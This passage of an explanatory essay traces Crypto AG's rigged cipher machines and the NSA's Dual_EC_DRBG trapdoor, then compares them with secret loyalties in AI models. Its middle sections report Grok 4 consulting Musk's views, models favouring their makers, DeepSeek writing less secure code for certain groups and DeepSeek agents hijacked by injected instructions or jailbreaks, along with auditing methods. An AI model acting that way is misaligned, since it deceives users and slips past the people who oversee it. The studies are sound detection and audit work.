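Peter Frutiger, the head of research, repaired the MCC-314 in 1974, after Austria and Yugoslavia had found a weakness that the German cipher service had put there. In late 1976 the NSA discovered that he had also repaired the Syrian army's CSE-280s, and that it could no longer read the Syrian traffic. Heinz Wagner, the chief executive, fired him in March 1977. The CIA was furious with Wagner, because Frutiger had worked out the secret and now had a grievance. The NSA tried to find Frutiger another job without letting him know it was involved.

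Frutiger gave the newspaper NZZ am Sonntag a different account in 2020. He said he had known about the operation all along, had actively cooperated with the CIA and the NSA, and had quit because his conscience troubled him. Part of this is supported by the minutes of the 1975 meeting at Motorola, which list him alongside an NSA cryptographer and a CIA officer. He may have cooperated for years and then begun repairing machines when he could no longer stand it, but no public evidence settles whether he did.

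Jürg Spörndli found the most serious flaw in February 1979. He could break the HC-500 machines by comparing just 100 characters of an encrypted message with the original text. Reuvers and Simons credit him alone and think he had probably attended a seminar by Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography. Miller, who interviewed Spörndli, says he and his colleague Mengia Caflisch ran the tests together. Jenks had meant the algorithm to last at least 20 years, but it lasted less than two, and by then the company had sold more than 1,700 machines.

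The NSA had objected when Wagner hired Caflisch in 1978, because it thought her "too bright to remain unwitting". She soon designed a cipher that the NSA could not break, for a new machine called the HC-740. Fifty machines with her design were already in production when the company's managers found out. They put a rigged chip into the rest and sold the fifty to banks, which nobody was trying to spy on.

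Managers also told Spörndli several times to replace his own algorithm with a clearly weaker one from outside, as Crypto Museum's *Crypto AG* recounts. These instructions were so hard to justify that Wagner eventually told a few of the researchers that the company "was not entirely free to do what it wanted". They took him to mean that the West German government was imposing limits, and asked fewer questions. Both Spörndli and Caflisch stayed for years. Spörndli told Miller that he had sometimes consoled himself by thinking that the Americans ought to know what dictators were up to, but that he now considers this a poor excuse.

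### Complaints and replacement chips

Customers found weaknesses too. In 1976 Italy and Egypt complained about the H-460, and Crypto AG took the machines back to fit a new cipher by Dave Frasier, another NSA cryptologist. The new cipher was stronger, but the NSA could still break it with more effort. Each country got its own variant, so it could not use its own machine to decrypt a neighbour's messages.

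The Egyptians were not satisfied for long. In the autumn of 1978 they told Crypto AG's head of research, who was visiting Cairo, that all shift registers were bad, including those in their T-450s, the teleprinter version of the H-460. He panicked and offered them the CRT-320, a secure model, but the NSA insisted that he withdraw the offer. Spörndli had meanwhile written his own repair for the T-450, which the NSA could not break either, and this caused a fierce argument inside the company. In the end, according to Crypto Museum's *T-450*, the head of research took Frasier's exploitable repair to Cairo and pretended he had invented it, and the Egyptians accepted it.

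The Argentine navy complained next. It had discovered the flaw in the HC-500 series in June 1979, a few months after Spörndli did. The CIA suspected that Frutiger had tipped off the Argentines but never proved it. Frasier had already designed a repair, and Wagner flew to Buenos Aires and offered it at once. For the HC-520, an engineer soldered in three new memory chips to replace the old ones, as Crypto Museum's *Hagelin HC-520* describes.

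The Argentines took the chips, but they also hoped to use the flaw to read their neighbours' messages, and asked Crypto AG not to warn them. A customer that found a weakness therefore did not necessarily want others to know, which helped the company keep its other customers.

Each repair stopped the known attack but also made the cipher harder for the NSA to break. The scheme depended on the NSA being able to do more with its Cray supercomputers than a customer's experts could. The German cipher service relied on clever programming until it got a Cray in 1985.

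Other countries could exploit the weaknesses too. Cuba could probably read at least some H-460 traffic from 1984, and in 1988 it shared its methods with the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. Iraq broke Iran's T-450 messages with Soviet help soon after Iran bought the machines in 1983, although the Iranians had made this much easier by sending several messages with the same key. Jenks's ciphers had no equivalent of a trapdoor value, so any country with enough skill and computing power could break them.

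### Widman's repairs and reassurances

The operation lost both of its main designers in mid-1979, when Jenks left the NSA and Frasier died. The agencies recruited Kjell-Ove Widman as scientific adviser that year, and he had to win over both customers and engineers.

Around the time he settled in, the partners agreed on rules for rigged algorithms, which Miller quotes from the German history. A weakness had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if found, "easily masked as implementation or human errors".

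Widman's redesign of the HC-500 cipher appeared in 1981 and could withstand advanced known-plaintext attacks. The basic key of the HC-520 grew from 10 letters to 20, which raised the number of possible keys from about 10¹⁴ to about 10²⁸. But the NSA and the German cipher service could still read the messages as easily as before. Widman admitted to customers that the old cipher had weaknesses. He said that the company had developed it before he arrived and that he would now fix it. Most of this was true, which probably made customers more likely to believe the rest.

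After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina concluded that its enemies had been reading its messages. Widman went to Buenos Aires and told the Argentines that the NSA had probably broken an old speech scrambler, a type of device known to be insecure, but that the HC-500 machines were unbreakable. They kept buying the machines. Miller reports from the CIA history that the United States passed intelligence to Britain during the war, but Reuvers and Simons say that the NSA refused to help the British and that the Dutch navy showed the British how to break the Argentine ciphers.

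When Chile threatened to buy from the American company Datotek, Widman replied that Datotek would never get an export licence, which he could say safely because the NSA had influence over the decision. He also promised the Chileans a cipher of their own. When the Egyptians complained again, he asked them what was wrong. They named features unrelated to security, so he concluded that they were guessing.

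His colleagues were harder to deal with than his customers. He found that the most demanding part of the job was reworking the secure ciphers they had designed before he came and giving them a reason for the changes. He also had some principles, and refused to make readable equipment for certain customers.

### How much the agencies could read

According to Reuvers and Simons, whose account rests largely on the CIA's own history, the NSA was reading about 57 percent of the encrypted messages it intercepted in 1977. Without the operation, it would have read an estimated 29 percent or less. They also give figures by type of machine for around 1980.

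| Type of machine | Share of intercepted traffic the NSA could read |
|---|---|
| Older mechanical Hagelin machines, such as the M-209 and C-52 | 82% |
| CX-52 | 50% |
| Electronic machines with American or German influence on the design | 96% |
| New machines from Gretag, which had refused to cooperate | About 7% |

Sabotage explains little of the 82 percent, because the older machines were weak without it. The contrast between 96 and 7 percent is better evidence that the rigging worked. The 29 percent estimate is less certain because it depends on what customers would otherwise have bought. Most of the other manufacturers were also cooperating with Western intelligence, so some of those customers might have bought another weakened machine.

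Miller also reports that at times, including in the 1980s, Crypto AG's machines accounted for roughly 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded, and that American codebreakers could read 80 to 90 percent of Iran's messages. Bobby Ray Inman, who ran the NSA during the Iranian hostage crisis, said he could answer President Carter's questions about Iranian reactions about 85 percent of the time. In NPR's *Uncovering The CIA's Audacious Operation That Gave Them Access To State Secrets*, Miller says this intelligence did not get the hostages freed before Carter left office. Rigged machines also produced intelligence only if customers used them. When a large sale to Nigeria had produced none after two years, a company representative investigated and found the machines in a warehouse, still in their original packaging.

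### Why open cryptography closed the route

The method relied on customers knowing much less about ciphers than the NSA did. In the late 1970s academics began to study cryptography openly, and by the late 1980s the NSA expected to struggle soon to design exploitable algorithms that could survive academic scrutiny. Some governments had also learned enough to make their own equipment, and Saddam Hussein insisted that Iraq do so.

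Public standards were a more direct obstacle. The US government published the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977 and its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), in 2001. Anyone can read the full description of either cipher and try to break it. DES had a short key of 56 bits, but critics could see this and argue about it, unlike the flaws in Crypto AG's machines, which were hidden from customers.

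A published standard also lets customers check whether a supplier has secretly substituted a weaker algorithm. They can encrypt the same text with the same key on the machine and on any independent program, and a substituted algorithm will produce a different result. Crypto AG's customers could not make this comparison, because each cipher existed only in the products the company sold them.

The NSA took this threat seriously. When Philips put DES into the PX-1000, a pocket device for sending encrypted text, the agency bought up the stock and in 1984 supplied another algorithm to replace it. Secret algorithms also became harder to protect once outsiders learned to study the chips themselves. *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* describes how researchers reconstructed a secret cipher from images of the circuits in the Mifare Classic, a widely used contactless chip. Several design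 flaws let them find any of the chip's 48-bit keys in seconds.

Some old machines stayed in use after better ciphers became available. Iran was still using the T-450 in 2003, more than thirty years after its launch. But once customers could ask for AES, a supplier selling a new product found it much harder to pass off a weak secret cipher as a strong one. Customers can check an AES product by comparing its output with a known correct result, because a correct cipher always gives the same result for the same text and key. This check doesn't work for a random-number generator, because its output is supposed to be different every time and there is no correct result to compare it with.

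## Ownership and control of an AI developer

Whoever controls an AI developer has at least as much power over the product as the CIA and the BND had at Crypto AG. They can choose the training data and which answers to reward in post-training, and they can hire or overrule the people who run the evaluations.

In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee (2026) worries most about company leaders and states. Senior executives can access the training systems directly and bypass monitoring that would stop an ordinary employee. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* gives an extreme example in which the leaders of an AI project build military robots that pass security tests and later carry out a coup.

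### Different versions for different customers

Crypto AG had to manufacture two kinds of machine and keep track of who received which. A company that runs its model on its own servers can instead send one customer's requests to a different set of weights. It can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before the user's message. In 2025 xAI's head of engineering, Igor Babuschkin, acknowledged a change to the system prompt of the company's chatbot, Grok. According to Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, the change was meant to make Grok ignore sources that mention Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump spreading misinformation.

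The same model can behave differently depending on who runs it. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, put 100 questions on topics sensitive in China to eight systems. Two were copies of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, one on DeepSeek's site and one on Amazon's servers. Of the two, only the copy on DeepSeek's site gave answers that stood out from those of the other models. China's censorship rules are public, so this is hardly a secret loyalty, but a buyer who has tested one copy of a model can't assume that another copy behaves the same way.

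The researchers could make this comparison because DeepSeek had published the weights. Customers of a closed-weight model could compare answers with each other, but a model can answer the same question differently each time. They would need many repetitions to tell special treatment from chance, whereas one wrong result is enough to expose a substituted cipher.

### What disclosure would reveal

The CIA and the BND bought Crypto AG for a few million dollars and hid their ownership with bearer shares. An intelligence agency could hardly buy a leading AI developer in secret, because the developer would cost far more and its large investors, which publish accounts, would notice a change of control.

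Disclosing who owns a company doesn't reveal what the owner asks its engineers to do. Crypto AG kept operating for 24 years after Hans Bühler, a former salesman, named the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, on television. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, had also cooperated long before the CIA and BND bought him out. A state that wants similar cooperation from an AI company can offer the existing management contracts or favours, or in some countries serve it with a legal order.

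### What the staff would notice

AI developers employ many skilled people who can see the training data and the results. Crypto AG also employed skilled engineers, in smaller numbers, but its managers overruled or won over those who noticed flaws.

An AI engineer would have a harder time than Spörndli proving that something was wrong. Spörndli could show that he had broken a cipher with 100 characters of text. Someone who notices that a model is unusually favorable to one politician has only a suspicion, because models pick up many unintended habits, and a manager could truthfully say that this happens all the time. But the engineer can save examples and rerun the test on the next version, and other people can repeat it after release.

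In future, fewer people may need to know about a planted loyalty. Banerjee expects anyone planting one to give the job to an automated AI researcher, a system that can carry out research and training with little human help. An executive with such a system might not need someone like Widman. The instructions to the system would still leave a record, but the executive might control that record too.

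### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

Users can find things the staff missed or kept quiet about. In July 2025, within days of Grok 4's release, several users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this at the first attempt (Willison 2025, *Grok*). He asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and demanded a one-word answer. It searched X, Musk's social network, for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel".

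For another user, Grok instead searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, it compared both sides' arguments at length despite the one-word limit.

The system prompt, the most obvious possible cause, did not mention Musk. Grok readily repeated the prompt, which instructed it to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. Willison's best guess was that the model had information about who built it and who owned the company, so its reasoning turned to Musk when users asked for its own opinion. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this.

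xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It had added an instruction that Grok's answers must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The Decoder (2025) reported a further note in the prompt, which said that deferring to Musk was not the desired policy and that a fix to the model itself was on the way.

The explanation is believable, because a company trying to hide a loyalty would probably not have displayed the searches on the user's screen. But Crypto AG's owners wanted any weakness that was discovered to look like an honest mistake, so a supplier's plausible explanation cannot settle the matter by itself. The public evidence doesn't show that anyone planted the behaviour, though it does show that users can catch a crude preference very quickly when the model's reasoning is visible.

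### Favouring the company that made the model

Millions of users can miss a model's less obvious preferences. Finke and Casper tested whether AI companies' models treated their own company's controversies more gently than those of its competitors. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 of those companies' models to discuss them, using 25 prompt templates. They registered the plan in advance, so they could not choose the analysis after seeing the results.

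Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI favoured their makers, and the odds of so large a difference arising by chance were below one in 100,000 for each. The researchers found no such evidence for Alibaba, Meta or Google. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 means no favouritism and 1 means total favouritism, which is too small an effect to notice in a single conversation. A possible weakness is that a Google model helped select the stories, and Google was one of the companies tested.

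One of the stories was a blog post about Grok consulting Musk's posts. Asked what a reader should do about xAI in response, Grok 4.3 recommended "no changes" and praised the company's transparency. Claude, Anthropic's model, advised a reader to keep a subscription after a story about a customer who had waited more than a month for help with a bill. (The researchers chose these examples because they were unusually favourable, so they are not typical answers.)

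Users of these models had been getting answers that slightly favoured the companies behind them, and it took a large statistical test to establish this. Nobody knows whether the companies intended it. Finke and Casper consider whether the bias was designed deliberately, was a side effect of other choices, or came from a goal that emerged in training without anyone choosing it. A model could also pick up its maker's views from the maker's documents.

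### Comparing a model with its rivals

Both studies depended on having other companies' models to compare with. Arbabi and Kerschbaum turn each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. For each question they measure the distance from one model's answer to each of the others' and take the average, δ. The model's overall score is the average over all *N* questions:

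*D* = (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ*ₙ*) / *N*

They then test whether the suspect model's score exceeds the other models' scores by more than chance would explain. In a second method, another AI model grades the answers for evasiveness, refusals and slanted framing.

The score does not show which model is right. A model might stand out because it is the only one that answers frankly, and a slant that all the models share would not appear in the score. Crypto AG's customers faced a similar problem. Most of the company's competitors were also cooperating with Western intelligence, so a customer who compared two machines might have compared two weak ones.

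With open-weight models, researchers can compare internal workings as well. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a method for finding internal patterns that one model has and another lacks. The method found a pattern linked to Chinese government positions in both DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. The researchers tested how the pattern affected answers to 30 neutrally worded questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Taiwan. A customer of a closed-weight model cannot examine it this way, just as most of Crypto AG's customers could not analyse its ciphers.

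### Chinese models and insecure code

Insecure code would be more useful to a hostile state than a slanted answer about Taiwan, which is easy to recognise, because the customer might install the code without noticing the flaw. Two American companies have tested whether Chinese models write worse code for particular people.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) used the published weights of DeepSeek-R1, so filters on DeepSeek's website could not affect the results. The testers combined each of 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution in Tibet, and sent every combination five times, for 30,250 requests. An AI judge scored the code for security. When a person checked 85 of its scores, it had identified vulnerable code correctly 91 percent of the time.

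Vulnerable code appeared in 19 percent of the answers when the request included no description, and in 27.2 percent when it described an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, but it is 43 percent. The model gave at most 250 answers per description, so a single figure could be several points off, and with 121 descriptions a few are likely to look bad by chance. It is stronger evidence that the code also got worse when the request mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. The model refused 45 percent of the Falun Gong requests outright, sometimes after planning a complete answer.

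CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to follow them may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, which could make its work worse when those groups come up. This would be a case of emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow subject leads to bad behaviour in unrelated areas. The experiment cannot distinguish this from sabotage, but sabotage seems an odd explanation for flaws in code for Tibetan banks when the model also openly refused some requests.

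Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) tested whether AI models write worse code for the US government. In May 2026, the company's testers asked four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6, for the same program with and without a statement that it was for a US federal agency. With the statement, the score for security flaws rose by 130 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and by 20 and 5 percent for two other Chinese models. It stayed level for the fourth, Kimi K2.5, and fell by 18 percent for Claude. Kimi also had the lowest flaw score of all five models, as Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out, so a Chinese origin does not by itself predict bad code.

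Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* gives more reason for caution. Because of refusals, the testers could score only 1,016 of their 3,389 runs for flaws. They repeated key tests up to 15 times, and the published charts have no error bars. The headline comparison is between a US agency and no customer. A model might write a more elaborate program, with more places for mistakes, for any government. Comparing the US agency directly with a Chinese one would help rule that out. The design included a Chinese agency, but the chart omits it.

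The refusals are clearer evidence of political influence. Booz Allen wrote pairs of requests for American agencies, one directed at China and the other at Russia, and the Chinese models refused the requests directed at China much more often. According to the appendix, they refused these "in all cases", but the highest average refusal rate in its own chart is 80 percent.

Both testers have a commercial interest in their findings. CrowdStrike sells security products. Booz Allen is a US government contractor, and in its report it calls for a ban on Chinese models in government and critical infrastructure and advertises its own ability to test them. These interests do not make the numbers wrong, and both companies published details that weaken the case for alarm. Booz Allen says it found no backdoors and has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose.

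### The government's own tests of DeepSeek

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. CAISI has no product to sell, but it is part of a government that wants American AI to win. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked DeepSeek agents sent fraudulent emails and gave away passwords. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

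These weaknesses are serious, but anyone can exploit them, so a state that wanted exclusive access would have little reason to plant them. Poor safety training explains them well enough. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. It did not test whether the American models repeated misleading US government narratives. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, introduced the results by saying that "American AI dominates".

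CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, covers only capability and cost, so a buyer cannot use it to check whether the newer model has the same security problems. It put the model about eight months behind the American frontier and found it cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

### Frequent replacement

Iran used one type of Crypto AG machine for more than thirty years, while AI developers often replace their main models within months. This fast replacement is a real obstacle for an outsider or a lone employee trying to tamper with a model. Banerjee gives the hypothetical example of someone who plants a loyalty in a model in the ninth month of a year-long training run, which three more months of ordinary training then remove.

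An owner has less to worry about, because the owner also controls the next training run. Crypto AG's owners used each new product to introduce another cipher that the NSA could read. Banerjee warns that if AI systems come to train their own successors, a disloyal system could pass that disloyalty on to them without further help from the person who planted it.

When a developer replaces a model, investigators have another version to compare. Published weights are especially useful because the developer cannot recall them, and researchers can examine them years later with better tools. The public may lose access to a closed-weight model when the developer retires it.

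### How much of an advantage defenders have

None of these tests found a confirmed secret loyalty in a commercial model, but researchers have trained such loyalties into open models, and outside tests missed them. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* therefore argues that AI researchers should treat the problem as a priority. Public criticism and competition can deal with a preference that a company admits to, but not with a hidden one. The paper still calls the threat addressable because a secret loyalty has a particular beneficiary, which gives investigators something to look for.

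Banerjee, who also worked on that paper, develops this point by arguing that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, where a model acquires harmful aims that nobody chose. He gives five reasons, which seem strongest when the culprit is an employee or an intruder. The last column below covers the case where the culprit is the owner.

| Banerjee's reason | How a company could use it | If the owner is responsible |
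|---|---|---|
| The method of planting a loyalty may also reveal how to detect it | Try the method on a test model and study the result | Outside researchers would have to do this |
| A person has to give the automated researcher its instructions | Monitor the conversations | The owner may control the records |
| One actor is unlikely to have reached every AI company | Have rival models check each other's work | Customers can still do this |
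| Catching one loyalty can expose the person behind it | Dismiss or prosecute that person | A board, court or government has to act |
| There are few likely beneficiaries | Test the model's behaviour towards each one | Outsiders can do this too |

Banerjee calls the first reason weak, since planting a loyalty is not certain to reveal a way to detect it. The fifth reason is more promising. He counts about 25 people who deserve close attention, mostly senior officials and heads of AI companies, or between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes every technical insider with access to training. Finke and Casper's experiment shows that outsiders can run this kind of test when the beneficiary is obvious. A loyalty that appears only in rare situations would be much harder to find, even if the list included the person it served.

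The third reason depends on several independent companies having similar ability. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one will pull far ahead, leaving customers with no comparable company to judge it against. One government could also influence several companies at once.

### Who tests for loyalty to the government

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* examines that risk in the United States. Federal agencies have good reason to look for a model that secretly favours China or its developer, but the executive branch has much less reason to look for one that favours the president or other senior officials. Yet all the bodies able to test frontier models for the government, including CAISI and the NSA, belong to the executive branch.

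AI developers also depend on the executive branch. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them, each worth up to $200 million. Other parts of the executive branch grant export licences for chips, enforce competition law and decide which products agencies may buy. An official might never have to ask for a loyal model, because a company can work out what its most powerful customer wants. Hagelin's arrangement with Friedman also began without a contract, but Hagelin knew what he was agreeing to.

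Crypto AG's history supports the concern about government testers. The Swiss intelligence officials who best understood the problem kept quiet about it while benefiting from it.

The foundation wants Congress to set up an evaluator that the executive does not control, perhaps inside the GAO, which answers to Congress. It argues that AI companies might welcome this, because they could tell an official who wanted a hidden preference in a model that the evaluator would find it. The evaluator's chance of finding it would depend on how much access it had. In one experiment the foundation cites, auditors with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden goal, while a team that could only ask the model questions failed. Independent researchers can already test the commercial models that congressional offices use, but usually only by asking them questions.

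## Influence over a standard: the Dual_EC_DRBG random-number generator

Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator) is the best-documented case of a government weakening products through a standard. The NSA designed it, and NIST's 2006 standard included it as one of four approved generators. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reconstructs much of its history from emails, drafts and patent files.

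A computer can collect only a little true randomness from physical events, so it uses a generator to produce a long series of numbers from it. The generator keeps a secret number called the state. At each step it calculates an output and a new state. Anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output, so nobody should be able to work out the state from the outputs. Programs make some outputs public. For example, a web server sends each visitor a random number that any eavesdropper can see, and may use the next one to make a secret key.

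### Two points on a curve

Dual_EC_DRBG calculates with points on an elliptic curve, a set of pairs (*x*, *y*) that satisfy an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b* modulo a large prime. A fixed rule defines how to add two such points to get a third. Adding *s* copies of a point *P* gives the point *sP*. A computer can do this quickly even when *s* has nearly eighty digits, but nobody knows a practical way to find *s* from *P* and *sP*.

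The standard lists two points, *P* and *Q*, for everyone to use. From a state *s*, the generator calculates:

- an output, which is the *x*-coordinate of *sQ* without its first 16 bits
- the next state, which is the *x*-coordinate of *sP*.

An eavesdropper who recovers *sQ* from the output still cannot find *s*. But someone who knows how *P* and *Q* are related doesn't need *s*. Suppose that *P* = *dQ* for some number *d*. Then

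*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

The eavesdropper takes the point recovered from the output and multiplies it by the trapdoor value, *d*, to get the point that contains the next state. The eavesdropper can then run the generator just as its owner does. Whoever creates the points can easily set this trapdoor by picking *Q* and a secret *d*, then publishing *dQ* as *P*.

### The trapdoor in small numbers

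The same thing works in ordinary arithmetic modulo 23, where only the remainder after division by 23 counts. Raising a number to a power replaces multiplying a point. Let *Q* = 5 and *d* = 3. Then 5³ = 125, which leaves a remainder of 10, so *P* = 10. Everyone can see *P* and *Q*, but only the designer knows *d*.

Say the state is 7.

- The output is 5⁷ = 78,125, which leaves 17.
- The next state is 10⁷ = 10,000,000, which leaves 14.
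- The designer sees only the 17 and cubes it. 17³ = 4,913, which also leaves 14.

The designer now has the secret state and can calculate that the next output will be 5¹⁴, which leaves 13.

An outsider could find *d* in this example by trying successive powers of 5, and would reach 10 on the third try. The real curve allows about 2²⁵⁶ values for *d*, and the best known methods would take around 2¹²⁸ steps to find it. No computer can do that, so only someone who already knows *d* can use the trapdoor, even though anyone can read the whole design.

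### The sixteen missing bits

The most common version of the generator computes a 256-bit *x*-coordinate and publishes 240 of its bits, so the attacker has to consider 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possibilities for the other 16. About half of these don't belong to any point on the curve, which leaves about 32,768 candidates. Each candidate belongs to two mirror-image points that lead to the same next state, so the attacker needs to test only one of them. The attacker multiplies that point by *d*, calculates what the generator would produce next, and keeps the candidate whose result matches the real next output.

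In the small example, suppose the generator publishes only the last digit of each output, so the attacker sees 7 instead of 17. The full output must have been 7 or 17. Cubing them gives possible next states of 21 and 14, which would produce outputs of 14 and 13. When the generator publishes a 3, the attacker knows the state was 14.

Discarding many more bits would have closed the trapdoor. If the generator had discarded half of each *x*-coordinate, the attacker would have had 2¹²⁸ possibilities to try. The output was also not evenly random, which gave NIST a separate reason to discard more bits. Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, told NIST about this bias in March 2006, and Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, two researchers based in the Netherlands, published a better attack in May. The NSA said no fix was needed, and NIST accepted this.

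### A revision that repaired the trapdoor

A program can mix extra data, such as the time, into the generator's state before each request for random numbers. In the 2006 version, this often defeated the trapdoor. The attacker could calculate *sP*, but the generator used *s*′*P*, where *s*′ is the result of mixing the extra data into *s*. Knowing *sP* does not help the attacker find *s*′*P*, even if they can guess the extra data.

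In March 2007 NIST added a step that moves the generator to a new state at the end of every request. The new state comes from *sP*, which the attacker can calculate. The generator then mixes the extra data into a number the attacker already has, so the attacker only needs to guess the data.

The official reason for the change was to protect the last random number if somebody later stole the generator's internal state. Bernstein and colleagues point out that mixing in fresh data right after each output would have done this more simply and more fully. This makes the change look suspicious, although a designer with no interest in the trapdoor could have made the same choice.

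### One draft for three standards bodies

The design passed through X9, NIST and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards institutes. X9, a committee that writes American standards for the financial industry under the rules of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), began work on random numbers in 1998. The NSA and NIST were members of X9, and the NSA contributed Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST prepared its own publication in parallel, with nearly the same text.

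Several NSA employees took part in a NIST workshop in July 2004, but Don Johnson of the security company Entrust presented the generator. Johnson argued that its "increased assurance" justified its slow speed. According to Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014), in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, even a well-optimised version was about a hundred times slower than the alternatives.

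John Kelsey, one of the two NIST employees named as authors of the publication, was not an expert on elliptic curves. In an internal draft he tried to explain why the generator was secure, then added, "I'm really blowing smoke here," and asked for help from someone who understood the attacks. He turned to the NSA, among others, for that help.

ISO was already well advanced with a different standard. In 2003, 19 of the 24 voting countries approved its draft, and most of the comments were about small corrections. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement based on the X9 draft, which included Dual_EC_DRBG with the same *P* and *Q*. ISO published a standard containing the generator in 2005. In one leaked memo, the NSA called starting this effort "a challenge in finesse". Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014)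 quotes another passage, in which the agency wrote that it "became the sole editor".

### Who knew before publication

On 27 October 2004 Kelsey emailed Johnson, under the subject line "Minding our Ps and Qs in Dual_EC", to ask where *Q* came from. Johnson replied that it was, in essence, the public key for some random private key. Anyone who had that private key could open the trapdoor. Johnson added that *Q* could have been generated so that nobody had such a key, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote ten years later that he hadn't understood at the time why this mattered.

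In January 2005 Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, a Canadian elliptic-curve company, filed a provisional patent application that described the trapdoor. They proposed using it to give law enforcement a spare key, and noted that web servers send random values suitable for this without encrypting them. They also described ways to prevent the trapdoor, such as deriving *Q* from a hash, a calculation that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can control the result. The US patent office sent the application to the Department of Defense for a secrecy review that spring, so Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the NSA knew of the trapdoor by April 2005.

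Brown later said that he had tried to make the possibility public, "at first quietly". The full application appeared online in July 2006, a month after NIST's standard, but hardly anyone noticed it until December 2013.

According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft also reported the problem to the X9 committee in 2005. The NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted devices that already used them to qualify for government certification. It did not object to other users generating their own points.

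X9 and NIST therefore added an optional method for doing so. A user who followed it would have closed the trapdoor. But the standard recommended the NSA's points without identifying who had made them or explaining what their maker might be able to do. A product also had to use those points to get the certification that federal agencies require. The developers of OpenSSL asked their testing laboratory whether they could use other points and learned that they could not. No known commercial product used the optional method.

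### The warning of 2007

In August 2007 Ferguson and his Microsoft colleague Dan Shumow gave a short talk at Crypto, the main annual conference of cryptographers. They showed that whoever had made *P* and *Q* could predict the generator's output after seeing a small amount of it. In their tests, 256 bits were always enough. They said they were not accusing NIST of deliberately putting in a backdoor.

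The security writer Bruce Schneier told readers of *Wired* that November not to use the generator under any circumstances. NIST answered that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have," the secret numbers, and kept the generator in the standard.

Most academic cryptographers thought the matter was settled, because they assumed nobody would choose a generator that was slow and biased and might have a trapdoor when the same document offered three better ones.

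### RSA and the default setting

The security company RSA made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in BSAFE, a library that other companies built into their own products, so programmers who kept the default got the generator without having to choose it. By 2014 NIST had also certified more than 50 encryption modules that included Dual_EC_DRBG, but that count doesn't measure use, since a module can include a generator that nobody ever switches on.

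The NSA paid RSA $10 million to make the generator the default, according to two people familiar with the contract who spoke to Menn (2013) for the Reuters story *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*. That was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned the previous year. Most of the dozen current and former RSA employees Menn interviewed thought the company had been wrong to accept, though several said government officials had misled it by presenting the generator as an advance in security.

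RSA had led the fight against the Clipper Chip in the 1990s, but by the time of the deal many of its best engineers had left, and business managers handled the contract, according to the longer version of the story in the Lincoln Daily News. RSA adopted the generator before NIST had approved it. An official familiar with the proceedings said the NSA then cited the generator's early use inside the government as an argument for approval.

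RSA (2013) "categorically" denied entering into a secret contract to put a known flawed generator into BSAFE. It said it chose the generator as the default in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption, and that customers could always pick another. It also said it had never signed a contract with the intention of weakening its products. These denials leave open the possibility that RSA took $10 million to set the default while believing the generator was sound. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, called the statement a "quasi-denial".

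In early 2014 RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, gave another reason, saying the default had helped the company meet government certification requirements. This may explain why RSA offered the generator, but RSA could have made any of the standard's three faster generators the default. RSA also had a seat on the X9 committee, where some members knew about the trapdoor from 2005, though no public evidence shows that RSA's representatives did.

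### Breaking web connections

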